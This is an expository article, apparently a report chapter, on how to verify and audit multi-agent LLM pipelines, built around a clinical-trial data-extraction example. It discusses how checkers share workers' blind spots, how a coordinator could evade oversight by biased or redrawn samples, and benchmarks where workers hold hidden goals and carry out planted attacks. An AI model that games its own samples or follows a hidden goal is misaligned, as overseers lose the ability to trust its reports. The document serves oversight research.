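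These studies compare answers, but a checker sees the worker's answer before judging it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested that situation with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered a question, and a fresh instance of the same model then judged the answer. On average, these instances accepted 71% of the wrong answers. Each model also judged the other five models' wrong answers, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a checker that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

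A checker can still repeat the worker's error when the answer is hidden and it has to solve the problem from scratch. When Jin and colleagues tried this with questions that a model had already got wrong, the new answer matched or was compatible with the original error 79% of the time. Image reading is an unfavourable case, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general image questions than on medical ones. Still, the shared errors persisted under the conditions that pipelines rely on for independence, which are a fresh context and no access to the worker's reasoning.

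### Do models favour their own output?

Earlier studies found that models acting as judges choose their own answers too often, and their authors attributed this to self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control that those studies lacked:

1. Take a question that the judge itself answered badly, along with a better answer from another model.
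2. Record the probability that the judge picks its own bad answer.
3. Replace that answer with a bad answer to the same question from a third model, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. Only the difference can come from favouring its own work.

Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after the subtraction. The rest came from judges that were unsure which answer was right. On mathematics problems, for example, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answer 33% of the time but picked other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Some larger models did favor their own answers. Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers to general knowledge questions 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers, though this was on only 58 questions. All the models tested are now old.

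This result need not conflict with the finding that all six image models went easier on their own errors, because the two experiments measure different things. Roytburg and colleagues put a better answer beside the bad one, whereas the image models saw a single answer, as a checker in a pipeline does. A model's own wrong answer is the one it already found most plausible for that image, so it may accept the answer again even without any bias toward its own work. That would explain why hiding the author's name did not remove the effect.

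A model's results from checking its own work are easy to misread unless another model checks the same work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check difficult mathematical proofs step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's proofs, so Gemini may have missed its own errors because they were hard to see. All three models in the comparison caught errors more easily in the proofs of the weakest one, Claude Sonnet 4. If this holds generally, a better worker makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are harder for a checker to notice.

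For pipeline design, outright favouritism by the checker looks like a smaller problem than the weaknesses it shares with the worker. A checker is least reliable on questions it could not have answered itself, and when it runs on the same model as the worker, those are largely the questions the worker got wrong.

### Fresh contexts, different vendors and tests

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the usual remedies. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviewers searched for the errors under ten conditions, with 90 sessions per condition. The study scored them using F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct.

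When reviewing the text, a fresh session of the same model scored 28.6%, and the session that had written it scored 27.1%. The difference is not statistically significant. The fresh reviewer also lacked the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. The result gives little support to the common vendor claim that a fresh reviewer judges much better.

Two fresh reviews by the original model together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The errors found by any two sessions of the original model overlapped by 52%, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions of different models. However, the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from a third vendor, did no better than the original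 model reviewing its own work.

An auditor would object that the same-model sessions behind these results have no raw output on file. Song excluded one run in which 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the record. An earlier report by Song found a significant benefit from fresh sessions, but that benefit disappeared in the new analysis.

A checker that runs on the same model as the worker can still help if it does something the worker did not. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), the checker can focus only on one claim, look up the source again, recompute a figure, or investigate a point on which several attempts disagreed. Shared blind spots remain in claims that no instance tests.

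Jin and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure, MirageCheck, which always uses the same model in fresh contexts. Applied to a patient count in the trial job, it would go like this:

1. One instance reads the report without seeing the table and gets 240, where the worker entered 212. The difference becomes a neutral question: "How many patients did the investigators assign to a treatment group?"
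2. Another instance gets only the report and the question. It records what it finds, and the harness freezes the record.
3. A third instance gets the frozen record and the two numbers in random order, and decides which one the record supports. The row keeps its approval only if the answer is 212.

On medical images, this lowered false acceptance by 14.6% compared with the best method that re-solved the problem without seeing the answer. A simpler version of the test withdrew 23.9% of the wrong approvals and 12.1% of the correct ones. The improvement is modest and requires several extra model calls per row. If the first instance also gets 212, there is no disagreement to investigate.

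Ordinary programs avoid shared misreadings when checking anything they can compute. A few lines of code can test whether each effect size lies inside its own confidence interval, for all 500 rows and with very little computation. That test would probably have caught the misplaced decimal point in row 377 if it was in the effect size. The same program cannot distinguish the number of patients randomised from the number analysed. For a program, $s$ is near 1 for the faults somebody thought to test for and 0 for the others. A model that writes the test can also build its own misreading into it.

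Any checker's detection rate can be measured. Kim, Garg and colleagues advise calibrating each pairing of judge and model on data with known answers. In the trial job, someone could add 20 rows with deliberate errors to those the checker reviews and count how many it rejects. Those rows should include the kinds of mistake the workers make, because a checker that spots random typos may still miss a wrong definition.

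### Does inspection deter a model?

A spot check can make people work more carefully even when it finds nothing. *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that sampling motivates suppliers to improve their processes, because a returned lot costs them money. If an inspector reads one row in ten, a worker gains on average by making up a row unless the penalty is more than ten times the effort saved. If the inspector misses half the made-up rows they read, the penalty has to be about twenty times the effort.

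A worker instance has nothing comparable to lose. Worker 3 had returned its rows and finished its part in the run before the checker opened any of them, and a rejection led to a new brief for a different instance. Telling a worker in its brief that someone will check five of its rows might still change what it writes, since any text in the context can do so. But that effect would come from the wording and could appear even if nobody checked. Comparing identical jobs with and without the warning, and with and without actual checks, would show whether either one changes what workers write.

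If a developer uses the verdicts to train the model, rejections change how later instances behave, which is closer to a consequence. But training would reward approved work, so if the checker approves half of the bad work it reads, that half would be rewarded too. Jin and colleagues found a related problem without training, when they returned the verdicts to the image models as feedback. After five rounds, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the checker's approval, while only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected.

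Inspection can still influence the people who run the pipeline. A company that pays for every rejected batch has a reason to choose a better model or write clearer briefs. It can also inspect more heavily where past inspections have shown poor quality, a rule that NIST quotes from Harold Dodge, a pioneer of acceptance sampling, who described it in 1942. This rule works even if the worker has no motive to do well. A harness could record a failure rate for each model and each type of brief, and draw fifteen rows instead of five wherever the rate is high.

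Sampling is also much better at exposing wholesale fabrication than isolated errors. If a worker invents all 50 of its rows, a competent checker can detect the fabrication from any five of them, and even a checker that misses half of all bad rows has a 97% chance of rejecting at least one of the five. This holds only if nobody on the producing side can choose or predict which rows are checked, but in the trial job the coordinator drew the sample.

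## Who checks the coordinator?

In the trial job, the coordinator drew the sample, wrote the test the sample had to pass, and decided what the failures meant. Accountants would object to this arrangement however capable the coordinator was. Classical internal control assigns four functions in a transaction to different people, so that nobody can both make an error and hide it. The functions are authorisation (approving the transaction), custody (handling the money or goods), record keeping (entering the transaction in the books), and reconciliation (comparing the books with something independent, such as a bank statement or a stock count).

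| Function | In a company | In the trial job | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Approving a purchase | Writing the specification and briefs, accepting batches | Coordinator |
| Custody | Holding the goods | Writing the rows, joining the files | Workers and a small program |
| Record keeping | Entering the purchase in the books | Logging decisions, writing the sign-off | Coordinator, alongside the harness log |
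| Reconciliation | Counting the stock against the books | Comparing rows with reports | Checkers, on rows that the coordinator picks |

The coordinator gives up custody but keeps most of the other duties. A purchasing manager in the same position could not carry anything out of the warehouse, but could approve an invoice for goods that never arrived, record them as received, and send the stocktaker to count other shelves.

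### A tidy record of bad work

Suppose the group asked for the number of patients randomised, but the coordinator wrote "patients analysed" in `spec.md`. Some patients dropped out in 400 of the 500 trials, so those 400 rows will have the wrong count. The workers follow the specification, and the checker passes all 50 sampled rows because it judges them against the same specification. By the usual rule for a clean sample, the error rate should be no higher than about 6%, but it is 80%. Every instance kept within its permissions, and the log has no gaps and an intact hash chain, but no check compared the specification with the request. An outside auditor could find the mismatch by reading `request.txt`, but only if the group had worded its request precisely.

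A biased sample can do similar damage even when the specification is right. Suppose 25 rows are wrong, all from the 100 reports that give two different patient counts. A random sample of 50 rows would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. But if the coordinator avoids reports that workers had described as difficult, perhaps to get quick, clear verdicts, it may draw all 50 rows from the other 400 reports and miss every error. The log entry, "5 rows per batch, sent to checker-1", would be the same in both cases.

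A coordinator that could discard samples and draw again could also get a clean one by chance. In a table just over the group's limit, a random sample of 50 has an 18% chance of missing all the bad rows, so at least one of five samples would be clean 63% of the time.

None of this requires bad intentions. A single agent doing the whole job could make the same mistakes and could also alter rows unseen, so taking production away from the coordinator is still an improvement. But the briefs, receipts and verdicts can make a bad table look well supported.

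### How labels sway a coordinator

A coordinator also decides which instances to trust, and usually nobody reviews that decision either. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, using a benchmark called TrustFork. The benchmark's coordinator can't inspect or change the files and has to act through four workers, so it is close to the pure coordinator of the trial job.

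The benchmark has 30 scenarios, each with a hidden danger such as a web page containing planted instructions or an add-on that steals data. One of the four workers has a private goal that leads it to ignore the danger, carry out the attack or try to gain authority. The other three serve the user. The coordinator sees a list of the workers, each with a label that may give its model, its tier (frontier or efficient) or whether it belongs to the coordinator's model family. The label can be true, false or hidden. In some tasks the coordinator must consult two or all four workers, and in others it may choose how many.

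In one run, a user wanted to free disk space with an installed cache cleaner, whose script deletes every cache directory. The workers' family labels were reversed, so a model from outside the coordinator's family was labeled as a member and a real member was labeled as an outsider. Because of these labels, the coordinator let the outside model run the cleaner and only let the real member inspect the script. Another worker checked the action after the deletion, and the task ended as a success.

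Mao's group tested eight models as coordinators on the OpenCode harness and four of them on each of two other harnesses, OpenClaw and Pi. That gave 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs. The table compares tasks with true and reversed family labels on OpenCode.

| Share of tasks in which | True label | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| the coordinator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| the risky worker received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
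| its response became the main basis for the decision | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| its response governed what was done | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The top row must use a narrower definition than the row below it, since a worker could hardly receive work in 62.3% of tasks and respond in only 25.9%. The near-tripling is therefore a poor guide to how much labels change the outcome. The rise of about seven points in the bottom row is a better one. Swapping two workers' model names had a similar effect on who received work, raising the risky worker's share from 64.2% to 79.1%. Reversing the tiers hardly changed that share overall.

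These differences may come partly from the models rather than their labels. Seven ways of displaying identity, three private goals and three consultation rules make 63 combinations, and each scenario has 63 tasks, so each combination ran with only one of the four possible line-ups of models. In Mao and colleagues' worked examples, the line-up changes together with the label. Running every label with every line-up would separate the effects of the models from those of the labels.

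In the headline result from Mao's group, the coordinator adopted or acted on the risky response in 72.0% of the runs where another worker's evidence contradicted it. That is an average over the 16 systems, which ranged from 48.0% to 100.0%. Such contradictions were fairly rare. In 760 runs, under 3% of the total, the risky worker kept its authority after a contradiction, so the percentages for single systems may rest on few cases. No response had evidence against it in 73.2% of tasks when the coordinator could choose how many workers to ask, and in 48.8% when it had to ask all four.

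On OpenCode, Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6 had the lowest scores for harm at the end of the run, yet they followed contradicted advice in 92% and 100% of the relevant cases, respectively. An auditor who looked only at the finished work would have rated them best, even though their decisions were not the soundest.

The timing of a check made a large difference. Among tasks where all four workers answered and contradicting evidence arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% when the coordinator changed course before the first action and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. The coordinator also went on preferring the risky response more often when the correction came from the same model family (24.0% of tasks) than when it came from another (3.3%). These comparisons are between tasks that turned out differently, so easier tasks may explain part of the gap. But the case for checking early hardly depends on these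 figures, since a late check can't restore a deleted file, and the harm remained in 96.1% of the cases where the dangerous action went through. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which US federal agencies follow, also gives priority to preventive controls.

Mao and colleagues tried three defences with one coordinator, MiniMax-M3, on all three harnesses. Harm runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

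| Harm at the end of the run | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove that the labels are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Require a check before any action | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

They recommend hiding the labels because doing so improved 20 of 24 scores, including how often the coordinator noticed a danger. Yet harm went up slightly on two of the three harnesses. Proving the labels genuine was worse than doing nothing, probably because a genuine label doesn't reveal the worker's instructions but makes the coordinator trust it more. Requiring a check raised the time per task on OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds and barely reduced harm. A model judged all these runs, though on a sample of 96 it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time about whether the risky worker had kept control.

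For a pipeline like the trial job, the easiest lesson to apply is to hide model names from the coordinator when it assigns checks and keep them in the harness log for the auditor. The weak results on harm suggest that the coordinator's judgment also needs an outside check.

### An auditor from another vendor

Dong and Chen (2026), in *CrossAudit*, propose such a check for automated research. One agent produces the work, and an auditor from a different vendor judges it against a rulebook that a person wrote. The work and the audit reports live in separate repositories (folders whose full history of changes the software keeps), and neither agent can write to the other's. A piece of work goes through these steps:

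1. The producing agent saves its work to its own repository.
2. Software on the audit side works out from the saved version which files to audit and lists their hashes. It treats anything the producing side says about the scope as an unverified hint.
3. Scripts check what a program can decide, such as file format, units and whether calculations converged. If a script finds a serious fault, it blocks the work, and no model can waive the result.
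4. The auditor reads the work and the rulebook, but not the producer's prompts or reasoning. It can block the work only by citing a rule.
5. A program combines the results into a verdict. If the auditor's report is malformed or cites no rule, the case goes to a person.
6. Blocked work goes back for revision, normally for at most three rounds, after which a person decides. The next piece can proceed only with a receipt tied to the exact files, rulebook and report.

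In the trial job, the second step would have stopped the coordinator from controlling the sample, and the human rulebook would have stopped it from controlling how a patient count was defined. Duties are then divided much as accountants divide them, where a person authorises the work, an agent produces it, software keeps the records and an outsider inspects.

Dong runs a variant in a computational chemistry project. A research agent based on Claude plans and launches the calculations, and OpenAI's Codex audits them. The first audit took less than six minutes and blocked the work because file hashes disagreed and the origin of some changes was unclear. Over the first seven audits, the number of findings fell from 7 to 0, partly because the early audits covered a backlog. By 3 August 2026 the project had completed 21 audits, with a median length of six minutes. They had produced 23 distinct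 findings, 16 of them in the top two of four severity grades. Twenty of the findings were closed, meaning the producing agent made a change that named the finding and a later audit accepted it.

Those results show that such a loop can run unattended and that the two agents usually reached agreement. But nobody checked the work independently or ran the project without audits for comparison, so the results don't show how many of the findings were real errors or how many errors the auditor missed. The auditor model also changed during the project. One rule accounted for 25 of the 39 times an audit reported a finding, which suggests a script could do some of the auditor's work. Dong and Chen did not record how much human time the repairs took.

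They also tried to measure detection directly, using 30 artificial pieces of work, 20 of which contained a total of 43 planted defects. The scripts found 17 of the defects, a Claude auditor found 38, and a GPT-5.1 auditor found 41. But GPT-5.1 blocked all 30 pieces, including the ten clean ones, so its verdicts did not distinguish defective work from clean work. It blocked the clean files because it applied one rule literally. The rule required "each numeric entry" to have a unit and a source, and the numbers in those files had units but no sources. Claude followed the rule's apparent intention instead.

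An audit by another vendor's model then revealed that the answer key had been public from the start, and Dong and Chen withdrew the claim that the test was blind. The two auditors had also run in different harnesses and only once each, so the test can't show which vendor's model is better. Claude raised no false alarms on the ten good pieces, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 26%. The test does show that a second vendor's model provides a second reading of the rules, which is useful when the rules are clear but time-consuming when they aren't. The audit saves no time if every piece of work still ends up with a person.

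A smaller observation supports putting scripts before models. While preparing a later study, Dong and Chen asked an auditor to convert units before declaring two numbers inconsistent. The auditor quoted the right constant and read the right inputs, but its product was wrong by up to 0.0018 electronvolts, far more than the 0.000088 electronvolt discrepancy it was checking. A four-line script makes this comparison correctly every time.

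The design has several gaps. A wrong rule produces wrong approvals, just as a wrong specification does. A second vendor's model will still miss some of the same errors as the producer. The configuration file names the auditor's vendor, but nothing proves that the named model did the audit. The person who runs the system can rewrite the history before publishing it, or repeat an audit until it passes. Dong and Chen specify the protocol for one producing agent and leave open how it would assign blame among a coordinator and ten workers.

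A second version of their software lets the user give instructions in ordinary conversation, so some component has to decide whether a message changes the work, changes the rules or disputes a finding. That component, like a coordinator, could silently keep things from the auditor. They conclude that it is one of the parts one has to trust, and they log each of its decisions with the message that prompted it.

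### Ordinary code in the coordinator's place

A more drastic remedy is to keep models out of the coordinating role. Bernstein's *ADR-006* (2026), a design record for software that runs several coding agents, explains this choice. Ordinary Python code schedules tasks, assigns them, starts the agents and handles retries. A model can split a goal into tasks only if the user has not supplied a plan, and models can review finished work only if the user turns that option on. The scheduling code has no link to the module that calls models, so anyone reading it can confirm that no model takes part in scheduling.

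The developer had earlier used a model as manager in a competition. The model regularly stopped assigning work, which left all the agents below it without tasks, and better prompts did not fix this. With code, the same queue and the same agent states always give the same decision, so a developer can reproduce a wrong decision and write a test for it. Code helps an auditor as much. If the trial job's samples came from a program with a recorded random seed, the statistician could rerun the program and check whether it picked the same 50 rows. A program with a fixed acceptance rule would also have rejected the nine batches that the coordinator accepted on little evidence, provided that whoever wrote the rule understood sampling.

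The figures in the record are the developer's claims, not measurements. Coordination by code uses no tokens, by definition. The developer estimates that a model would have used "tens of thousands of tokens" to coordinate hundreds of tasks over days, but this is a modest saving, because a worker could use that many reading a few trial reports. The better argument for code is that a model manager's context grows with the number of agents and tasks. The developer found it already very large at 12 agents and expects it to be unmanageable at 30.

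This design makes Bernstein less flexible. The scheduler cannot judge whether a task description is ambiguous or whether two tasks can run at the same time. If a task reveals that the plan was wrong, the scheduler keeps following the plan until a person or an agent adds new tasks, or somebody calls the planning model again.

To repair batch 3, a program could have applied the rule "two failures in five rows, redo the batch", but it would have sent out the same brief, and the next worker would probably have entered the number of patients analysed again. The coordinator avoided this by comparing the brief with the specification and finding the missing word. A program that attached `spec.md` to every repair could reach the same result, but someone would have had to foresee the problem. Model coordination is worth its drawbacks mainly when such surprises are common. It is therefore better suited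 to building a large piece of software with uncertain requirements than to extracting 500 similar rows, where surprises are less likely.

Writing the scheduler in code also doesn't change who makes the most influential decision, which is the plan. If a model writes the plan and gets the specification wrong, the scheduler will carry it out every time. A program that assigns risky work to whichever worker has the label "frontier" will always follow a forged label, but an auditor can read that rule. Factory's product already uses a model for planning and a program for scheduling. This seems the sensible default, since scheduling gains most from being repeatable.

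### Splitting the coordinator into narrow parts

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Honest Agency Through Decomposed Coordination* keeps models in the coordinating role but divides the role among several components. It treats a single coordinator as a mistake because one component then sees everything, makes every decision and persists throughout the run. In the proposal, separate components split the task, rank priorities, allocate resources, route work, combine results, handle failures and monitor progress. Some are models with a narrow input, and others are lookup tables or simple programs. For major decisions, several coordinators plan independently, and any disagreement goes to a person or a more cautious fallback.

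In the trial job, one instance might write the specification from the request and a second might write the briefs. A program would start the workers and draw the sample, and a third instance would use only the verdicts to decide whether to accept the result. None of them could both define the patient count and approve the result. Having two instances write specifications independently would also expose an ambiguous request, if one defined the count as patients randomised and the other as patients analysed.

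The proposal includes no measurements, and some of it is open to doubt. Each additional handoff is another chance to lose a word, as happened with brief 3. A coordinator that receives only a short structured message, such as "success: true, confidence: 0.8", cannot tell when a reported success is wrong. Two planners running on similar models may also misread the request in the same way.

The Delegation Risk Framework also recommends older, weaker models for overall strategy, on the grounds that they carry less risk. The TrustFork results suggest that weaker models are less reliable coordinators. In each of the four model families, the efficient model was slower than the frontier model to change its assignments after new evidence. The two weakest coordinators, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5, left the most harm on every harness where they ran. A weak model may be safer where the main worry is what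 a capable one could plan, but in the trial job it would write the document that all 500 rows depend on.

### Logs, samples and signatures outside its control

If one instance has to keep the planning role, the harness can still take over the recording and the sampling. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a simple measure of how fully a log covers the events it should contain:

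$$C = \frac{M}{N_{\text{expected}}}$$

$N_{\text{expected}}$ is the number of events that should have happened under rules defined in advance, and $M$ is the number of those for which the record holds a valid entry. In the trial job, each of the ten batches should have a brief, a delivery, a draw and a verdict, so 40 events are expected. If the coordinator never had batch 7 checked, the record has 38 of them and $C$ is 0.95. If someone derives the expected number from the log itself, the missing draw and verdict are left out of both $M$ and $N_{\text{expected}}$, and $C$ is 38/38, or 1. The measure therefore depends on an accurate list of expected events that is independent of the log, and it can't reveal events that nobody thought to expect, such as a second draw that the coordinator discarded.

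Having the harness draw the sample prevents that, as long as the coordinator cannot request another one. The harness could let outsiders verify the draw by storing the hash of a secret random seed before the workers start and publishing the seed once their files are in. Anyone could then repeat the draw, and no worker could have predicted it. The harness operator still knows the seed, so a suspicious customer would want to add a number of its own. A random draw also doesn't protect against a wrong specification.

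Signatures deal with a different risk, a coordinator that alters what other instances reported. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, specify a format for shared work between people and agents. Every message passes through a coordinator, a piece of software that checks the sender's authority, routes the message and adds it to the log. They describe it as "not a trust-free oracle", and in the simplest installations as a trusted service. The optional protections against a compromised coordinator work as follows:

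- Each participant signs its own messages. If checker-1 signs "46 pass, 4 fail", the coordinator cannot turn this into 50 passes.
- A coordinator that suppresses a message can be found out, because the sender keeps a copy.
- Entries form a hash chain, and an outside service can hold proof of its state. Without that service, a coordinator that alone signs the receipts could show the customer one history and a regulator another.

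These protections suit people and long-lived services better than short-lived instances. Checker-1 stops running once it returns its verdicts, so the sender's copy exists only if the harness keeps it. The harness probably also holds the signing key, in which case whoever controls the harness can sign for every instance in the job. Shahid and colleagues say the protocol cannot address some failures, including a person who approves without reading and an agent that invents a citation. CHAP is also a draft, with working software but no study of how well it supports an audit.

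Brömme points out that a signature also doesn't show whether the signer had the authority to decide. Checking the signature wouldn't reveal that a coordinator had approved the wrong specification, because the signed approval would still be genuine, intact and dated.

### A person who samples the coordinator's decisions

All these remedies add something else that needs checking. An auditing agent can misread a policy or receive doctored inputs, and Brömme leaves open whether recording the audit too only moves the problem up a level. He asks at least for separate keys, a separate route for collecting evidence, and a person who periodically compares the auditor's findings with the original records. Companies end this chain of checks in a similar way. Senior managers can often override the controls beneath them, so internal auditors report to the board rather than to the managers they examine.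 In the trial job, the research group is the closest thing to a board.

The group could apply the same method to the coordinator, which makes far fewer decisions than there are rows. In the trial job it made about sixteen: the specification, ten briefs, two draws, a repair order, the acceptance of the other batches and the sign-off. The PCAOB advises examining every item whose error alone could exceed the tolerance. The group tolerates 15 bad rows in 500, and a single brief affects 50, so it would need to read the specification and all ten briefs. Sampling becomes useful in larger jobs with hundreds of small briefs, where no single brief could cause many bad rows.

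Reading the log takes little time but is easy to do badly. The people who checked finished work in TeamBench approved nearly all of it, and reviewers would probably do worse under a heavy load. A person who reads "number of patients analysed" in a list of sensible definitions may accept it without question. The log also shows only the decisions the coordinator made, not the alternatives it failed to consider.

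The group can avoid relying on an approval by doing a little of the work itself. Before the job starts, one member fills in five randomly chosen rows by hand, using the reports and without seeing any specification. These are the only rows in the job produced independently of the coordinator. When the table arrives, the group compares them with the pipeline's versions. If a wrong definition has spoiled 80% of the table, this comparison will expose it more than 99.9% of the time. For an error that affects only 5% of the rows, the chance is 23%, so the hand-made rows can supplement the checker's sample but can't replace it.

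## Can a failure be traced to its cause, and who answers for it?

A check against five hand-made rows will miss most small errors, so some will surface only after the group publishes its table. Suppose a reader notices that row 270 gives a dose of 50 mg, while the report describes patients who took 100 mg a day. The group must then find out which instance made the decisive error, which handoff passed it on, and which person or organisation has to answer for it. These questions can have different answers. A worker may have entered the figure because of a phrase in its brief, and the group still owes its readers a correction whichever instance made the error.

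*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes causal attribution (finding the agent that caused an outcome) from principal attribution (finding whoever authorised that agent). Causal attribution can fail because the record has gaps, because the decisive step is hard to find in a complete record, or because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions and no step was decisive. The paper treats the first two as problems that better record-keeping can solve. That seems too optimistic for the second, because programs given complete logs still often pick the wrong step.

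### Programs that look for the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing a failed run to its cause. Given the run's log, a method has to identify the responsible agent and the exact step of its decisive error. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single question, and their runs had at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents whose runs had up to 130 steps.

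The benchmark defines a decisive error by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let $\tau$ be the run, and let $Z$ be 1 for failure and 0 for success. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. *DCFA* (2026) extends the definition to runs in which no single correction would be enough, and chooses the correction that reduces the failure most. In the trial job, brief 3 spoiled much of a batch and a misplaced decimal point spoiled row 377. Under this rule, the brief is the decisive error and the decimal point is not, although someone still has to fix it.

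Three specialists labeled the failures in Who&When by reading the logs. They spent 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels until they discussed them. The ground truth is therefore their agreed judgment about what a correction would have done, which nobody confirmed by rerunning the systems.

In 2025, the best method for identifying the agent that caused a failure was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step that caused it was right in 14.2%. The best method for agents, which gave GPT-4o the whole log at once, found the exact step in about 13% of the short runs, compared with 19% for random guessing.

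Methods have improved a lot since then. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, have a model reconstruct how information moved through the run before it assigns blame:

1. The model links each step to the earlier steps it depends on, such as a delegation and its execution, or a retrieved figure and the calculation that used it.
2. It marks every step that may have violated the task's requirements.
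3. It traces where each marked step got its information and what later steps did with the result.
4. It compares the candidates and picks the earliest error whose correction would, in its judgment, have saved the run.

In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, a second agent used the table to compare two top-ten lists but left out the film in tenth place. The answer at step 19 was therefore five shared films instead of six. DeFA traced the error to step 16, as the specialists had. The retrieved table was correct, and step 19 only repeated the wrong count.

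Deng and colleagues tested DeFA with three current models. They also used 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose makers planted the errors and so knew their locations.

| | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, model reads the whole log at once | 62–63% | 15–18% | 61–73% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 69–72% | 49–53% | 69–72% |
| Who&When Pro, model reads the whole log at once | 67–72% | 68–72% | 89–92% |
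| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 75–85% | 76–80% | 93–95% |

The Pro figures probably overstate how well every method works, because even the simplest one finds about 70% of the planted errors but under 20% of the natural ones. On natural failures, DeFA is better mostly at finding the exact step, so an auditor who would read the surrounding steps anyway gets almost as much help from the simple method.

Run length is the bigger obstacle for a job like the group's. With its best model, DeFA found the exact step of the error in 45.8% of Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Ten workers that each open 50 reports would take at least 500 steps between them. In 17% of the Who&When runs, DeFA's final candidate steps did not include the true error.

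*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to keep people involved in failure attribution, citing the 14.2% figure and a later method that reached 36.2%. DeFA has since exceeded both figures, but it still misses the exact step about half the time, so a person needs to confirm its verdict. A second model is a doubtful substitute for that person, because when *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, gave several models the same final responses and correct answers, they disagreed about the detailed causes of failure.

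Totals over many runs are more reliable than verdicts on single runs. On the Magentic-One runs, all three of the 2025 methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. Such a program could therefore help the group decide which type of brief to improve, even if it were not accurate enough to justify blaming worker 6 for row 270.

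### Do named roles narrow the search?

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues offers indirect support for separating roles, because knowing which agent did what seems to reduce the number of steps to search. On the Magentic-One runs, they tried a combined method that first named the responsible agent and then examined only that agent's steps. It found the exact step in 12.3% of runs, compared with 7.9% when the model examined every agent's steps, but it used 70% more tokens.

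In the second experiment, Deng and colleagues removed the links between steps from the last stage of DeFA but kept the same candidate steps and evidence. Accuracy on exact steps fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. DeFA has to infer many of these links from the text, but a harness that logs which brief went to which worker could supply some of them directly.

Neither experiment ran the same tasks with and without separate roles. Separating roles also adds steps and handoffs, which lengthen the trace, and attribution does worst on longer traces. It is not yet known whether named roles help attribution more than the added length hurts it.

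### What kinds of failure occur

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sort failures by type instead of looking for one culprit. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups and covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reads the groups as three places where someone could install a check: the specifications that agents receive, the handoffs between them, and the criteria for calling the work complete. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists these shares:

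| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking | 23.5% | Approving wrong output (9.1%); checking partly or not at all (8.2%) |

The groups are less precise than their names suggest. An agent may repeat a step because its model is weak, yet the failure counts as system design. Only three modes in the middle group directly concern failures to communicate information: not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input, and withholding information. Together they make up 9.5%. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, an agent does not pass on something another agent needs, and the other does not ask for it. Two modes apply, so blaming only one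 agent would hide the other's failure.

These shares may not carry over to a pipeline with a pure coordinator. The systems behind MAST shared a workspace, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studies agents that keep their information private. Three failure modes, including lost conversation history and repeated steps, depend on a shared process and so do not arise between agents with separate contexts. Failing to ask for clarification and distorting the scope of a task become more serious. A worker can still repeat steps within its own context, but a larger share of failures will probably occur at the handoffs.

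MAST also has no failure mode for a worker that faithfully follows a bad brief, because the taxonomy describes agents' mistakes and this worker made none. The omission matters because bad plans can do harm. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than having no plan.

### A vague brief and a reasonable reading

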